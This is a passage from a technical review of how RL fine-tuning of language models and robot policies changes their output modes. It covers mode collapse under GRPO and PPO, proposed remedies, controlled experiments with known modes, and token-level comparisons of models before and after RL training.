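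Razin and colleagues also measured the effect on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, starting from the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no variation in reward and a low average reward. On two of these, the initial variation in a prompt's reward correlated with how much RL later changed its average reward, at 0.48 and 0.46. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16. To test whether poor exploration was the cause, the researchers also trained small classifiers with exact gradients, which require no sampling. RL still made little progress on the prompts with low variation. On the text datasets, a higher learning rate, a higher temperature and an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability out) did not help, but a short round of supervised training did. On one dataset, supervised training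 on 1% of the prompts, for 40% of the usual number of steps, let RL reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised stage. A little supervised training can therefore make a rare answer likely enough for RL to reinforce, and a study of sharpening that starts afterwards would miss that part of the change.

A mode that earlier RL has built up is slow to undo for the same reason. In *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) applied n policy-gradient updates that favoured one of two actions, then reversed the rewards and counted the updates needed to return to the starting policy. It always takes more than n. If the learning rate decays with the square root of time, it takes at least 3n − 4√n + 1, so undoing 10,000 updates takes at least 29,601. They compared this with a cross-entropy update,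 which treats the currently best action as the correct label in a classification problem. With a constant learning rate of 1, that update undoes 10,000 of its own steps in at most 12. But it ignores the size of the reward difference, and it needs good estimates for every action, which a language model choosing among whole answers doesn't have.

### Sampling a few answers at a time

The analysis so far assumes exact gradients, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from a group of G sampled answers. Because the advantages in the group sum to zero, the tabular update for answer a becomes (N_a/G)A_a, where N_a is the number of times a appears. The sampled frequency N_a/G replaces the probability in the exact equation, so the update is zero when a is not sampled.

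At a probability of 0.001, a group of 16 samples misses the good answer 98% of the time. If every other answer is wrong, a group that misses it produces no update. On average, the good answer appears in one group out of 63, so if a prompt comes up ten times during training, there is about a 15% chance that the good answer is sampled at least once. Dividing by the standard deviation helps less than the previous table suggests. One success among 16 samples has an advantage of 0.94 before the division and 3.87 after it, so the division increases the advantage at most about fourfold, however rare the answer.

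Under the exact gradient, two correct answers with equal probability stay equal, but sampling can also break the tie. In Geodesic's simulations with finite groups, runs that began at such a tie ended at different places, depending on which answer the first few groups happened to contain. Larger groups and a lower learning rate reduced the spread. So with finite groups, luck early in training can reverse a small lead that one correct answer has over another in the starting model.

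Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, ask when a group that misses a correct answer pushes it down. They sort a prompt's outputs into a limited number of correct and incorrect modes, which here means distinct types of answer, not local peaks. They call training "moderate sharpening" if no correct mode becomes less probable and "over-sharpening" if any does. With a KL penalty and unlimited samples, the optimum is the tilted distribution, which is always moderate. With a finite group, the policy that best fits the sampled data is instead

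π̂(a) = π_ref(a) exp(N_a A_a/(βG))/Z′

where π_ref is the reference model and Z′ makes the probabilities add up to one. A mode that isn't in the group has N_a = 0, so its probability is simply divided by Z′. If Z′ is above 1, every unsampled mode shrinks, whether it is right or wrong. Fan and colleagues prove that

Z′ ≥ 1 + (q(1 − q)/(βs))Δ

where q is the fraction of correct answers in the group and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Δ is the reference probability of the least likely correct mode in the group minus that of the most likely incorrect one. When Δ is positive, as it usually is once the model does well on a prompt, the unsampled correct modes lose probability.

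Suppose the reference model gives C1 a probability of 0.685, W1 0.155, C2 0.114 and W2 0.046, and a group of eight contains C1 six times and W1 twice. Then Δ is 0.53, and at β = 0.5 the theorem guarantees that Z′ is at least 1.46. Z′ is actually 1.85, and C2 drops from 0.114 to 0.062. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At the original starting probabilities, a group with four copies of W1, three of C1 and one of W2 has a negative Δ, but Z′ is 1.19 and C2 still loses probability.

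The theorem describes the policy that would fit one group perfectly, while a real update moves only part of the way toward it. With small steps, C2 gets a large boost whenever it appears, and the sampled updates follow the exact gradient on average. But large steps and long runs of samples without C2 can make it so rare that it may never appear again to get that boost. Fan and colleagues saw every run collapse onto a single label in a small classifier with two equally correct labels, described in the next section.

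### Changing the update

If the trouble comes from multiplying by the answer's own probability, dividing the reward by it, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes, is an obvious remedy. With this inverse probability scaling, the logits move at the rate

dθ_a/dt = r_a − π_a R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. The movement stops at the reward-proportional distribution, π_a = r_a/R, and the update is the same as in supervised training towards that distribution. With one good answer and one bad one, it gives exactly the times in the last column of the escape table, about 4 units instead of 506.

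In practice the method estimates π_a by the outcome's share of the sampled group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. But a group that misses an outcome still provides no information about it, so the 98% figure is unchanged. The method also depends on the definition of an outcome. If every long answer counts as its own outcome, nearly all of them appear once and the scaling has no effect. If the outcome is the final number, all correct solutions to a problem share it, and the method doesn't prevent one line of reasoning from displacing another. A reward-proportional target can also be undesirable when there are many poor answers. If one good answer earns 1 and 10,000 poor ones earn 0.01 each, the good answer's share is about 1%.

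Another remedy is to change the baseline in the advantage. The usual baseline is the average reward over all answers, so an answer that beats the average is reinforced every time it appears, without limit. The alternative is to subtract a running estimate of the reward for that particular answer. Once the estimate is accurate, the advantage is zero and the answer is no longer reinforced. If the estimates start at zero and each update moves only the sampled answer's logit, the total change in that logit is proportional to the answer's reward. The final policy is then the reward-tilted distribution, with a β set by the learning rates of the policy and the estimates, and equally good answers keep their starting odds without any KL penalty. However, this method needs a reliable estimate for each answer, and a language model seldom writes the same long answer twice. A second network would have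 to predict the estimates, and the guarantee would then depend on that network's errors.

Mei and Osband instead weight each update by a function of the product of the advantage and the answer's surprisal, −log π_a. In the limiting case, this discards all updates with a negative advantage. Sampling a bad answer then no longer raises the probability of a middling one. When the policy is concentrated on a suboptimal answer, the best answer gains on it, provided that the best answer holds at least an average share of the remaining probability. This removes the trap in the three-answer example but not the slow start. With only two answers, the limiting version still takes more than 500 units when the good answer starts at a probability of 0.001, because the updates are proportional to the good answer's probability.

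### What shared weights change

In a neural network, answers share weights, so an update that favours one answer changes the scores of others by an amount that depends on how much their gradients overlap. If K_ab measures the overlap between answers a and b, the tabular update becomes

dθ_a/dt = Σ_b K_ab π_b A_b

where θ_a now stands for the score that the network computes for a. The tabular model is the case in which K is 1 for an answer with itself and 0 for every other pair.

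At the starting probabilities of the four-answer example, the tabular rates are 0.195 for C1, 0.033 for C2 and −0.175 for W1. Now let C1 and W1 have an overlap of 0.95, as might happen if they share almost all their text and differ in one late step. C1's rate falls to 0.029 because penalizing W1 also slows C1's growth, and W1's rate becomes slightly positive. The log-odds between them change 20 times more slowly than in the tabular model, so the wrong mode lasts much longer. C2, which has no closely overlapping wrong answer, now rises faster than C1. The likelier of two correct answers therefore doesn't always pull ahead, and training is no longer guaranteed to preserve their order.

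Overlap can also help rare answers. If C1 and C2 had an overlap of 0.5 and there were no other overlaps, C2's rate would rise from 0.033 to 0.13, almost entirely because of samples of C1. Similarly, a prompt on which the model always fails can improve through training on other prompts, even though its own gradient is zero. A starting probability of one in a million is therefore a much weaker barrier for an answer that uses familiar steps than for one that is unlike anything the model already does.

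Fan and colleagues analyse how updates spread between related questions and expect the effect to be mostly harmful. They approximate the network as linear around its current weights and assume that the overlaps shrink by a constant factor from one question to the next. Under these assumptions, a mode that appeared in the group for one question can gain much more on a related question than a correct mode that did not appear. This gap grows with group size, even though larger groups make sampling on the original question more reliable.

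Convergence guarantees can also fail when inputs share weights. Mei and Osband prove that their method reaches the best policy in the tabular model, but they also construct an example with shared weights in which it can stop at a worse one, because updates for different inputs push the same weights in opposite directions. Still, when they trained a small neural network to classify handwritten digits, the method recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient. Geodesic warns that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. How well the tabular predictions hold for language models depends on the overlaps between real answers, which the theory takes as given.

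## Experiments in which the modes are known

Nobody has a list of the modes of a large language model, so it is hard to tell when training removes or adds one. In four studies, researchers avoided this problem by building a smaller or simpler system whose modes they knew in advance. They used "mode" to mean a type of behaviour, such as a label, a character or an answer format, so readers have to infer what the results imply for local optima.

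### Two correct labels

The smallest of these systems is the classifier of Fan and colleagues, which is close to the tabular model of the previous section. It takes four numerical features of an animal and assigns a probability to each of four labels: Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. The researchers trained it for 500 steps on Persian inputs only, with a reward of 1 for either "Cat" or "Persian" and 0 for the other labels.

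Every run collapsed onto either Cat or Persian, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups of samples delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Runs trained on raw rewards collapsed fastest. Subtracting the mean slowed the collapse somewhat, and dividing by the standard deviation slowed it further. Momentum and AdamW, an optimiser commonly used for language models, usually sped up the collapse.

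Each answer here is a single label, so all four labels are neighbours and the model has one mode at a time. Under exact gradients, whichever correct label started with the higher probability would keep it. If the label that training ends up favouring is random, sampling noise must have moved the mode to the other correct label in some runs, unless the two started with exactly equal probability. This contradicts both the strict and the middle readings, although it is little evidence about modes that start with a large lead. The experiment doesn't test the weak reading, because a method that only learns from sampled labels can't favour one it never samples.

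Fan and colleagues also tracked how often the classifier labelled Siamese inputs as Siamese while it trained only on Persian ones. They used three versions of the Siamese features, with cosine similarities to the Persian features of about 0.72, 0.57 and 0.48. Accuracy on Siamese inputs fell, and it fell faster when the groups were larger and when the breeds' features were more similar. RL can therefore weaken a correct answer to an input that never appears in training. But the design probably exaggerates the effect. The label "Siamese" received a reward of 0 on Persian inputs, so training directly lowered its score on the features that the breeds share. "Cat" is also a correct label for a Siamese, but a switch from "Siamese" to "Cat" counted as an error.

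### Behaviours built into a language model

Barzdukas and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a language model. They used supervised training to give Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, two characters named Alice and Bob. When a multiple-choice question is labeled "Distribution: A", Alice answers it correctly and Bob refuses. When the label is "Distribution: B", they swap roles. The model outputs a name, then either an answer letter or a zero for refusal. After training on 1,500 transcripts, it produced each name about half the time.

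The researchers then applied GRPO to 480 questions with the A label, using a reward that checked only the answer. The probability of Alice rose to almost 1. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, though the questions differed only in their label. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on A questions and fell from 44% to zero on B questions.

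Suppose the right answer to an A question is C. "I am Alice, the answer is [C]" and "I am Bob, the answer is [0]" differ by two tokens, and the outputs halfway between them are rare because Alice seldom refuses A questions and Bob seldom answers them. So before RL, both outputs are modes under one-token edits. As the middle reading describes, RL strengthens the first and shrinks the second, which stops being a mode once it is less probable than the output in which Alice refuses.

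RL seems to have changed little else. In preliminary runs with sampling at temperature 1, accuracy on A questions rose from 30% to 60%. We would expect this if Alice was right 60% of the time both before and after RL, and the only change was that her share of the answers doubled. The 40% starting accuracy in the main results comes from greedy decoding, which magnifies small imbalances between the two names.

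The strict reading fails in a version with unequal shares, where RL changed the most common behaviour twice. Each prompt included a year, and three characters answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Their shares of the supervised transcripts were 80%, 15% and 5%. RL on questions from 2025 raised the 2025 character to 81%, and further RL on questions from 2026 raised the 2026 character to 96%.

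The first of these RL stages also allows a comparison at equal reward, since the 2025 and 2026 characters both answer questions from 2025. The ratio of the 2025 character to the 2026 character in the transcripts was 3 to 1. After the stage, the 2025 character had 81%, which leaves at most 19% for the 2026 character, so the ratio was at least 4.3 to 1. This fits policy-gradient theory, which predicts a widening gap, better than it fits the KL-penalised optimum, where the odds stay constant. But the difference is small, and the model's own starting odds may not have matched those of the transcripts.

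A larger version had twenty characters, each of which answered questions with three of six labels. RL on questions labelled A, D and F raised the probability of the character "ADF" to almost 100%. Nine other characters answer any single A question just as well, so the rewards on that question don't favor ADF. ADF becomes more likely because it also earns rewards on D and F questions, and the model uses the same weights to choose a name on all of them. Training on other prompts can therefore change the odds between equally rewarded answers to one prompt, which the tabular model rules out.

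The effect doesn't depend on names. In another version, the model reasoned in either English or Chinese, and reasoning in Chinese led to correct answers only on B questions. RL on B questions never rewarded the language, but the share of reasoning in Chinese rose from 42% to 97% on B and from 40% to 95% on A. Correct answers on A fell from 55% to 11%.

These results are good evidence that RL can select among existing modes and reverse their order, but weaker evidence that it creates no new ones. The answers in the versions with names are only about a dozen tokens long, and the supervised stage had concentrated the model's probability on a few fixed templates, which left little room for new modes to form. The experiments also did not seriously test the weak reading, because all the winning behaviours were common enough at the start for RL to sample them easily.

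### Models pretrained on known answer formats

Supervised training had installed the characters just before RL, so those modes did not form during pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so that RL started from purely pretrained models. Besides general mathematical text, the training data contained up to three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then trained the models with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

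In run after run, one format came to dominate, usually within the first pass through the problems. It was not always the most common format at the start or the most accurate one.

| Model and pretraining data | Format that took over | Its share before RL | Its accuracy before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | 28%, against 62% for OpenMathInstruct1 | Higher |
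| 150M, TinyGSM and eight passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 | The larger share, much as in the first run | Lower than TinyGSM's |
| 1B, all three collections | Ordinary language | The smallest of the three | Lower than TinyGSM's |

As in the first row, the format with the highest accuracy before RL won in most runs. The log-odds equation predicts this if we treat the format as a single choice and hold each format's accuracy fixed. With only two formats, the more accurate one gains from the first step. If another 10% of answers are in neither format and always wrong, a less accurate format with 62% of answers can widen its lead over a more accurate one with 28% for a while, but only if it is at least 92% as accurate, and it eventually loses.

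The second row contradicts this prediction. RL favoured the less accurate format, and the model ended up less accurate than the one in the first row. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of RL fine-tuning. A possible explanation is that RL also improves the solutions within a format, so a format that starts out less accurate can win if it improves faster. This might also explain the third row. The researchers suggest that the larger model is better at reaching correct answers in ordinary language, while the smaller one depends on simple code.

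The takeover is more complete than the KL-penalised optimum would allow, even when the penalty is so weak that the optimum amounts to conditioning on correctness. If 28% of answers to a problem are in the TinyGSM format and 62% are in the other, and TinyGSM answers are right twice as often, conditioning gives TinyGSM 47% and the other format 53%. It would give one format almost 100% only if the other were almost always wrong. The near-total takeover therefore probably comes from the path that policy-gradient training takes.

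A comparison with expert iteration supports this explanation. Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on them. Except that duplicates are removed, the first round is close to conditioning the model on correctness. Expert iteration shifted the model only mildly towards a single format, while under GRPO one format took over, as it did under PPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute the mild shift to restarting from the pretrained model in every round, which would also keep the result close to the starting distribution.

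A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect. With the penalty's weight raised from 0.001 to 0.01, the small model trained on all three collections still produced mostly TinyGSM-style solutions but kept producing some in ordinary language. Its pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, was about the same with either weight. Its pass@64 stayed stable with the higher weight but fell slightly by the end of training with the lower one.

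At the level of formats, the strict reading fails because a format with 28% overtook one with 62%, but the weak reading survives because each winner already appeared in the starting model's samples. The middle reading is harder to judge because the researchers sorted answers by the formats in the pretraining data, so a new kind of solution within one of those formats would not have counted as a new mode. In a run with only TinyGSM data, RL made the solutions more uniform, down to the type of quotation marks around the comment that restates the question. This resembles sharpening within a format, but accuracy also rose, so more than style changed.

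### Policies for simulated robots

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, studied diffusion policies, which turn random noise into movements and first learn by imitating demonstrations. In the simplest task, a point moves across a plane to one of four goals. To see how the policies adapt, the researchers rotated the four reward peaks by 22.5 or 45 degrees before starting RL.

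The researchers compared three ways of fine-tuning: updating the policy's weights, adding small learned corrections to its movements, and steering it by choosing its input noise while its weights stay fixed. The table shows the number of modes on which the policy succeeded at least 80% of the time, averaged over three runs. The figures after the arrows are for the same method with a regulariser designed to preserve diversity, where the researchers tested one.

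| Task and number of modes | Updated weights | Added corrections | Steered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals rotated by 22.5° (4) | 2.33 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 1.33 |
| Goals rotated by 45° (4) | 1.67 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Lifting an object (2) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 0.67 → 1.67 |
| Avoiding obstacles (24) | 6.33 → 9.67 | 1 → 7.33 | 2 → 10 |
| Walking robot (4) | 1.33 | 3.67 | 1 → 3.67 |
| Kitchen tasks (24) | 0.67 | 1 | 1 → 2.33 |

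Without the regulariser, fine-tuning usually raised the overall success rate but reduced the number of ways the robot succeeded. Before RL, the obstacle-avoidance policy could reliably use 20 of the 24 routes, and afterwards it could reliably use between one and six. However, on a simple reaching task, which the table omits, all the methods kept both modes.

The regulariser gives each episode a random code z, and a steering network uses this code to choose the noise. Another network, q, tries to guess the code from the states s that the robot visits. The policy receives an extra reward of

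λ (log q(z | s) − log p(z))

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code and λ is the weight of the bonus. The bonus is large when the guess is confident and correct, so different codes have to produce distinguishable behaviour. Training begins with this bonus alone, which separates the behaviours already in the policy, and adds the task reward later. With four equally likely codes, the bonus can average at most log 4, or 1.39, before weighting. Longhini and colleagues measured 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06 for policies that had learned from demonstrations of one, two and four goals. For the steered walking robot, neither an entropy bonus nor a bonus for novel states kept more than one mode, while this regulariser kept 3.67 on average.

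Some of the collapse follows from the reward. The routes around the obstacles differ in length, and Longhini and colleagues think this favoured the shorter ones. If shorter routes earn more, a policy can increase its reward by dropping the longer ones, and we learn little from this about how RL treats equally good modes.

With the rotated goals, whether a policy keeps its modes depends on how a mode is defined. A policy that reaches the new goals must end its paths in new places. If the original goals were evenly spaced, a 45-degree rotation puts each new goal halfway between two old ones. The end points would then cluster where the demonstrations had gaps, even for a policy that the researchers count as keeping all four modes. The middle reading is therefore false for positions on the plane, although it can still hold for the choice among four goals.

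The steering results are relevant to the weak reading. On the kitchen tasks, where the robot completes three subtasks in any order, steering raised the success rate from 0.00 to 0.99 without changing the pretrained network. The network could evidently already make the right movements, but it rarely if ever combined them into a full success. A rate that rounds to 0.00 could be almost 0.5%, or about five successes in 1,024 attempts, so the result doesn't prove that RL found behavior that a realistic number of samples from the pretrained network would miss. When the goals moved by 45 degrees, the average success rate was only 0.33 with steering but 1.00 with updated weights. Choosing among movements that the network can already make may not be enough when the task requires different ones.

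### A direct test for a language model

Longhini and colleagues acknowledge that modes are usually defined as local maxima of a probability density, but they consider this definition impractical for diffusion policies, which don't provide the density in a usable form. Language models, by contrast, can calculate the exact log-probability of any given answer. A researcher could use these log-probabilities to search for local optima, though none of the four studies does.

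Two answers are neighbours if they differ by one token. An experimenter can draw a pool of answers from both the starting model and the trained model, then move from each answer to its most probable neighbour under the starting model, repeating until no neighbour is more probable. The result is a mode of the starting model. The experimenter then repeats the climb from the same pool under the trained model.

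An old mode has survived if it is still more probable than all its neighbours under the trained model, and otherwise it has vanished. A mode of the trained model is new only if at least one of its neighbours was more probable than it was under the starting model. Its absence from the first search isn't enough, because that search may have missed it. The pool has to include answers from the trained model, since new modes may be far from anything the starting model usually writes.

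For short answers, this check can be exact and take little compute. Replacing one token and leaving the rest of the answer alone can only produce a more probable answer if the new token is more probable than the whole remainder of the old answer, from that position to the end. If the remainder has probability q, fewer than 1/q tokens can meet this condition. For a 12-token answer with a total probability of 0.3, at most two replacements per position are possible, so there are at most 24 other answers to score. The mixtures that Barzdukas and colleagues built would therefore be a good starting point. For a 500-token answer, the condition rules out almost no replacements near the beginning. The researcher would have to score only the most likely ones, and could then establish only that the answer is probably a mode.

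Comparing the log-odds of pairs of answers to the same prompt would help to identify what training has done. With a right-or-wrong reward, the theory predicts different patterns:

| Final distribution | Both answers correct | Both answers wrong | One correct, one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | Log-odds multiplied by α | Log-odds multiplied by α | Log-odds multiplied by α |
| Reward tilting | Unchanged | Unchanged | Shift by 1/β towards the correct answer |
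| Exact tabular policy gradient, no KL penalty | Gap widens, order stays | Gap narrows, order stays | Shift towards the correct answer |

The pairs of wrong answers are especially useful because sharpening widens the gap between them, while the policy gradient narrows it. If the order of two equally rewarded answers reverses, none of the three patterns fits, and sampling noise or shared weights are likely causes. The researcher should repeat the RL run with several random seeds, since a reversal caused by chance in early sampling should not appear in every run. The test should also include prompts that RL never used, because training on one label strongly changed the answers to another.

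Two controls would help to interpret the counts. The first is a model trained towards the power distribution, which by definition has the same modes as the starting model. The number of modes this model appears to lose gives a rough idea of how many losses come from imperfect training or search. The second is a model trained on correct solutions with supervised learning until it reaches the same KL distance from the starting model as the RL model, measured on the same prompts. If it loses as many modes as the RL model, the loss may come from the amount of change and not from anything particular to RL.

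Several things could distort the result:

- **Decoding temperature.** Greedy decoding can turn a 51% to 49% split into 100% to 0%, so the scores should use temperature 1 and no top-p cut-off.
- **Prompt template.** RL often uses a chat format that a purely pretrained model has rarely seen. Both models should receive exactly the same text, ideally in more than one format, or the test may partly measure how well the trained model has learned the template.
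- **Answer length.** Longer answers tend to be less probable, and RL can change how long answers are. Replacing single tokens keeps the length fixed, but it can miss a more probable answer that is one token shorter, so the test should be repeated with insertions and deletions. Dividing the log-probability by the length would not solve this, because it changes the ranking and therefore the modes.
- **Search budget.** More starting points and more candidate replacements find more modes and expose more false ones. Both models need the same budget, and the counts should be checked again with a larger one.

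Under the one-token neighbourhood, many modes will differ only in wording, so a second version of the test could replace whole reasoning steps, or group answers by method and compare each group's total probability. But the totals would be estimates from samples, and the results would depend on how the researcher grouped the answers.

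## Comparing next-token choices before and after training

Finding the modes of long answers would require scoring too many altered answers to be feasible. A method that takes less computation is to give the starting model and the trained model the same prompt and the same opening part of an answer, called the prefix, and record the probability each model assigns to every possible next token. Repeating this at each position shows where RL has changed the model's choices. Four studies from 2026 made such comparisons on models trained with RLVR for mathematics. All four found that the two models differ at only a small share of positions, but reached different conclusions from those positions.

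### One prefix, two models

Both models have to be given the same prefix. If each model wrote its own answer, the texts would differ from the first mismatched token onward, and any later difference in token choice could come from the earlier text as well as from the training. The experimenter still has to decide which model writes the prefixes. Whichever model writes them, the comparison shows where the other model would have chosen a different token, but it gives no information about answers that both models rarely write.

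Researchers compare the top-1 tokens of the starting and trained models, check how the starting model ranked the trained model's top-1 token, and measure the divergence between the two next-token distributions, often with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. The JS divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It is zero for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69.

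Divergence measures how much probability has moved and does not depend on how the tokens are ranked. If there are only two possible tokens and their probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the JS divergence is 0.02, although the top-1 token has changed. If the probabilities instead change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence is about 0.10, although the ranking is the same.

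If "outputs" means next tokens, a changed top-1 token refutes the strict reading of the sharpening claim at that position. The strict reading may still hold for whole answers, because sharpening the distribution over whole answers can change top-1 tokens, while lowering the temperature cannot. The two versions are the same only at the last token of an answer.

A looser version of the claim is that RL selects among continuations to which the starting model already gives a fair probability. This version is compatible with many changes in the top-1 token. If the new top-1 token used to be second with a probability of 0.3, the starting model already sampled it three times out of ten. But ranking second doesn't by itself show that a token had a fair probability, because when the top-1 token has a probability of 0.999, the second has at most 0.001.

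### Where the models differ

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, with two models trained from it by RL. One, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets a single update raise a token's probability further. The prefixes came from the trained models' answers to AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, with 32 answers per problem.

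The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Meng and colleagues computed it after a top-p filter of 0.7, which can hide changes in confidence. A token with a probability of 0.71 in one model and 0.99 in the other counts as certain in both, so the divergence is zero. But they found a similar pattern without the filter, so the filter doesn't explain why the changes are so sparse. The pattern also held for three other starting models, one from a different developer.

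Supervised fine-tuning of the same starting model on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed more positions, and by larger amounts, so not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes. However, the difference could come from the training method or the data, because the supervised model learned from another model's text while the RL models learned from their own.

Meng and colleagues then looked only at positions with a divergence above 0.1. The top-1 token had changed at roughly 70% of them. Across all these positions, including those where the top-1 token had not changed, the trained model's top-1 token was among the starting model's top three in over 90% of cases for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. Its starting probability was below 0.01 in about 5% of cases for DAPO and in almost none for SimpleRL. Most of the promoted tokens therefore already had a non-negligible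 probability in the starting model.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found similar figures using prefixes from the starting model. They tested four pairs of Qwen models with greedy decoding on MATH-500, 500 competition problems mostly easier than AIME's. The entropy in the table is that of the next-token distribution.

| Starting model and RL method | Top-1 changed, new token in the old top 5 | Top-1 changed, new token outside the old top 5 | Mean old rank of the new token | Starting model's entropy, relative to unchanged positions |
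|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

The paper's text states that every token training promoted to first choice was already in the top five, but its table shows a few that were not. For the PPO model, these make up about 3% of the positions where the first choice changed, or one in every 830 tokens overall. An answer of ordinary length could easily contain one, and these averages don't show whether such tokens matter more than the rest.

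Akgül and colleagues conclude that RL acts at "decision points", where the starting model is uncertain how to continue. Meng and colleagues found this for SimpleRL, but DAPO also changed many tokens about which the starting model had been confident. Both results can be right, because the changed positions can have high average entropy even if the starting model was confident at many of them. But the difference between SimpleRL and DAPO means that the entropy pattern depends on the training method, and it may be weaker for methods that allow larger updates.

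### Swapping tokens between the models

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions account for the gain in accuracy. In one experiment, the starting model generates the answer, but the trained model supplies the next token wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold. A second experiment reverses the two models' roles. The counts below are averages per answer, excluding swaps where both models gave the same token.

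| Trained model and test | RL tokens put into the starting model's answers | Accuracy | Starting model's tokens put into the RL model's answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 26% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → under 8.5% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% → under 4% |
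| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

In each case, swapping at most about a tenth of the tokens was enough to produce the whole gain or remove it. When the researchers capped the number of swaps and let the main model generate the rest alone, accuracy changed gradually as the cap rose, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. Many of the swaps led to different continuations even though the tokens would look interchangeable to a reader.

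A few swaps can still carry a lot of information. The trained model chooses each token it supplies based on all the text so far, and 38 choices between two options can distinguish about 270 billion continuations, while an AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers. The experiment therefore shows that the trained model's advantage acts through a few positions, but not that the advantage is simple or that the starting model could easily have found the same choices.

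Akgül and colleagues ran a similar test on their four pairs, with greedy decoding throughout. Wherever the top-1 tokens differed, they used the trained model's token, and they report that this reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the procedure outputs the trained model's top-1 token at every position, whether or not the two models agree, and so produces the same text the trained model would have written by itself.

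Replacing the tokens at these positions with random alternatives from the starting model's top 20 gave no improvement, so changing the token is not enough by itself to help. They also inserted the trained model's token wherever the starting model's entropy exceeded a fixed threshold, without checking whether the two models differed. This affected between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens, and it matched the trained model's performance for the 7B GRPO pair, came close for the PPO pair and recovered part of the gain for the other two. So the starting model's uncertainty is a good guide to where RL has made a useful change, but the right token still has to come from the trained model.

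*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several ways of choosing the positions. Its preferred measure is the signed difference

Δ log p = log π_RL(token) − log π₀(token)

where π_RL is the trained model and π₀ the starting model. The difference is positive if RL has made the token more probable and negative if it has made it less so. The starting model samples a token, and if Δ log p for that token is below a threshold, the procedure replaces it with a sample from the trained model. On AIME 2024, replacing around 10% of tokens by this rule matched the trained model's accuracy. Rules based on KL divergence needed more replacements, and rules based on entropy needed more still.

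The weak result for entropy is another reason to doubt that RL changes only uncertain positions. But the comparison favours the signed difference because a rule based on divergence or entropy replaces a token even when the starting model has sampled one that the trained model also favours. The signed rule keeps such tokens, so it can use fewer replacements without being any better at finding the positions where the models differ.

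### The RL-REPLACE decoder

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used a rule without a threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pretrained model, with GRPO and then combined the two models in a decoder called RL-REPLACE, which writes an answer as follows:

1. Both models receive the prompt and the text so far, and each computes its next-token probabilities.
2. The decoder compares the two top-1 tokens.
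3. If they are the same, it samples the next token from the starting model, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If they differ, it takes the RL model's top-1 token.
4. It appends the token to the text that both models receive and starts again, until the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

On the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem, the starting model was right 10.0% of the time, the RL model 19.3% and RL-REPLACE 18.4%. RL-REPLACE took about 4% of its tokens from the RL model and recovered 90.5% of the RL model's gain over the starting model (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered 107% of the gain for this pair of models, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

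This design separates changes in token ranking from changes in confidence. Suppose RL raises the probability of a token that was already ranked first from 0.6 to 0.95. RL-REPLACE samples from the starting model when the two models' top-1 tokens agree, so it leaves out this increase. Since it still recovers most of the gain, extra confidence in tokens that were already first seems to contribute little. However, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 already sharpens the starting model, so the result might differ at a temperature of 1.

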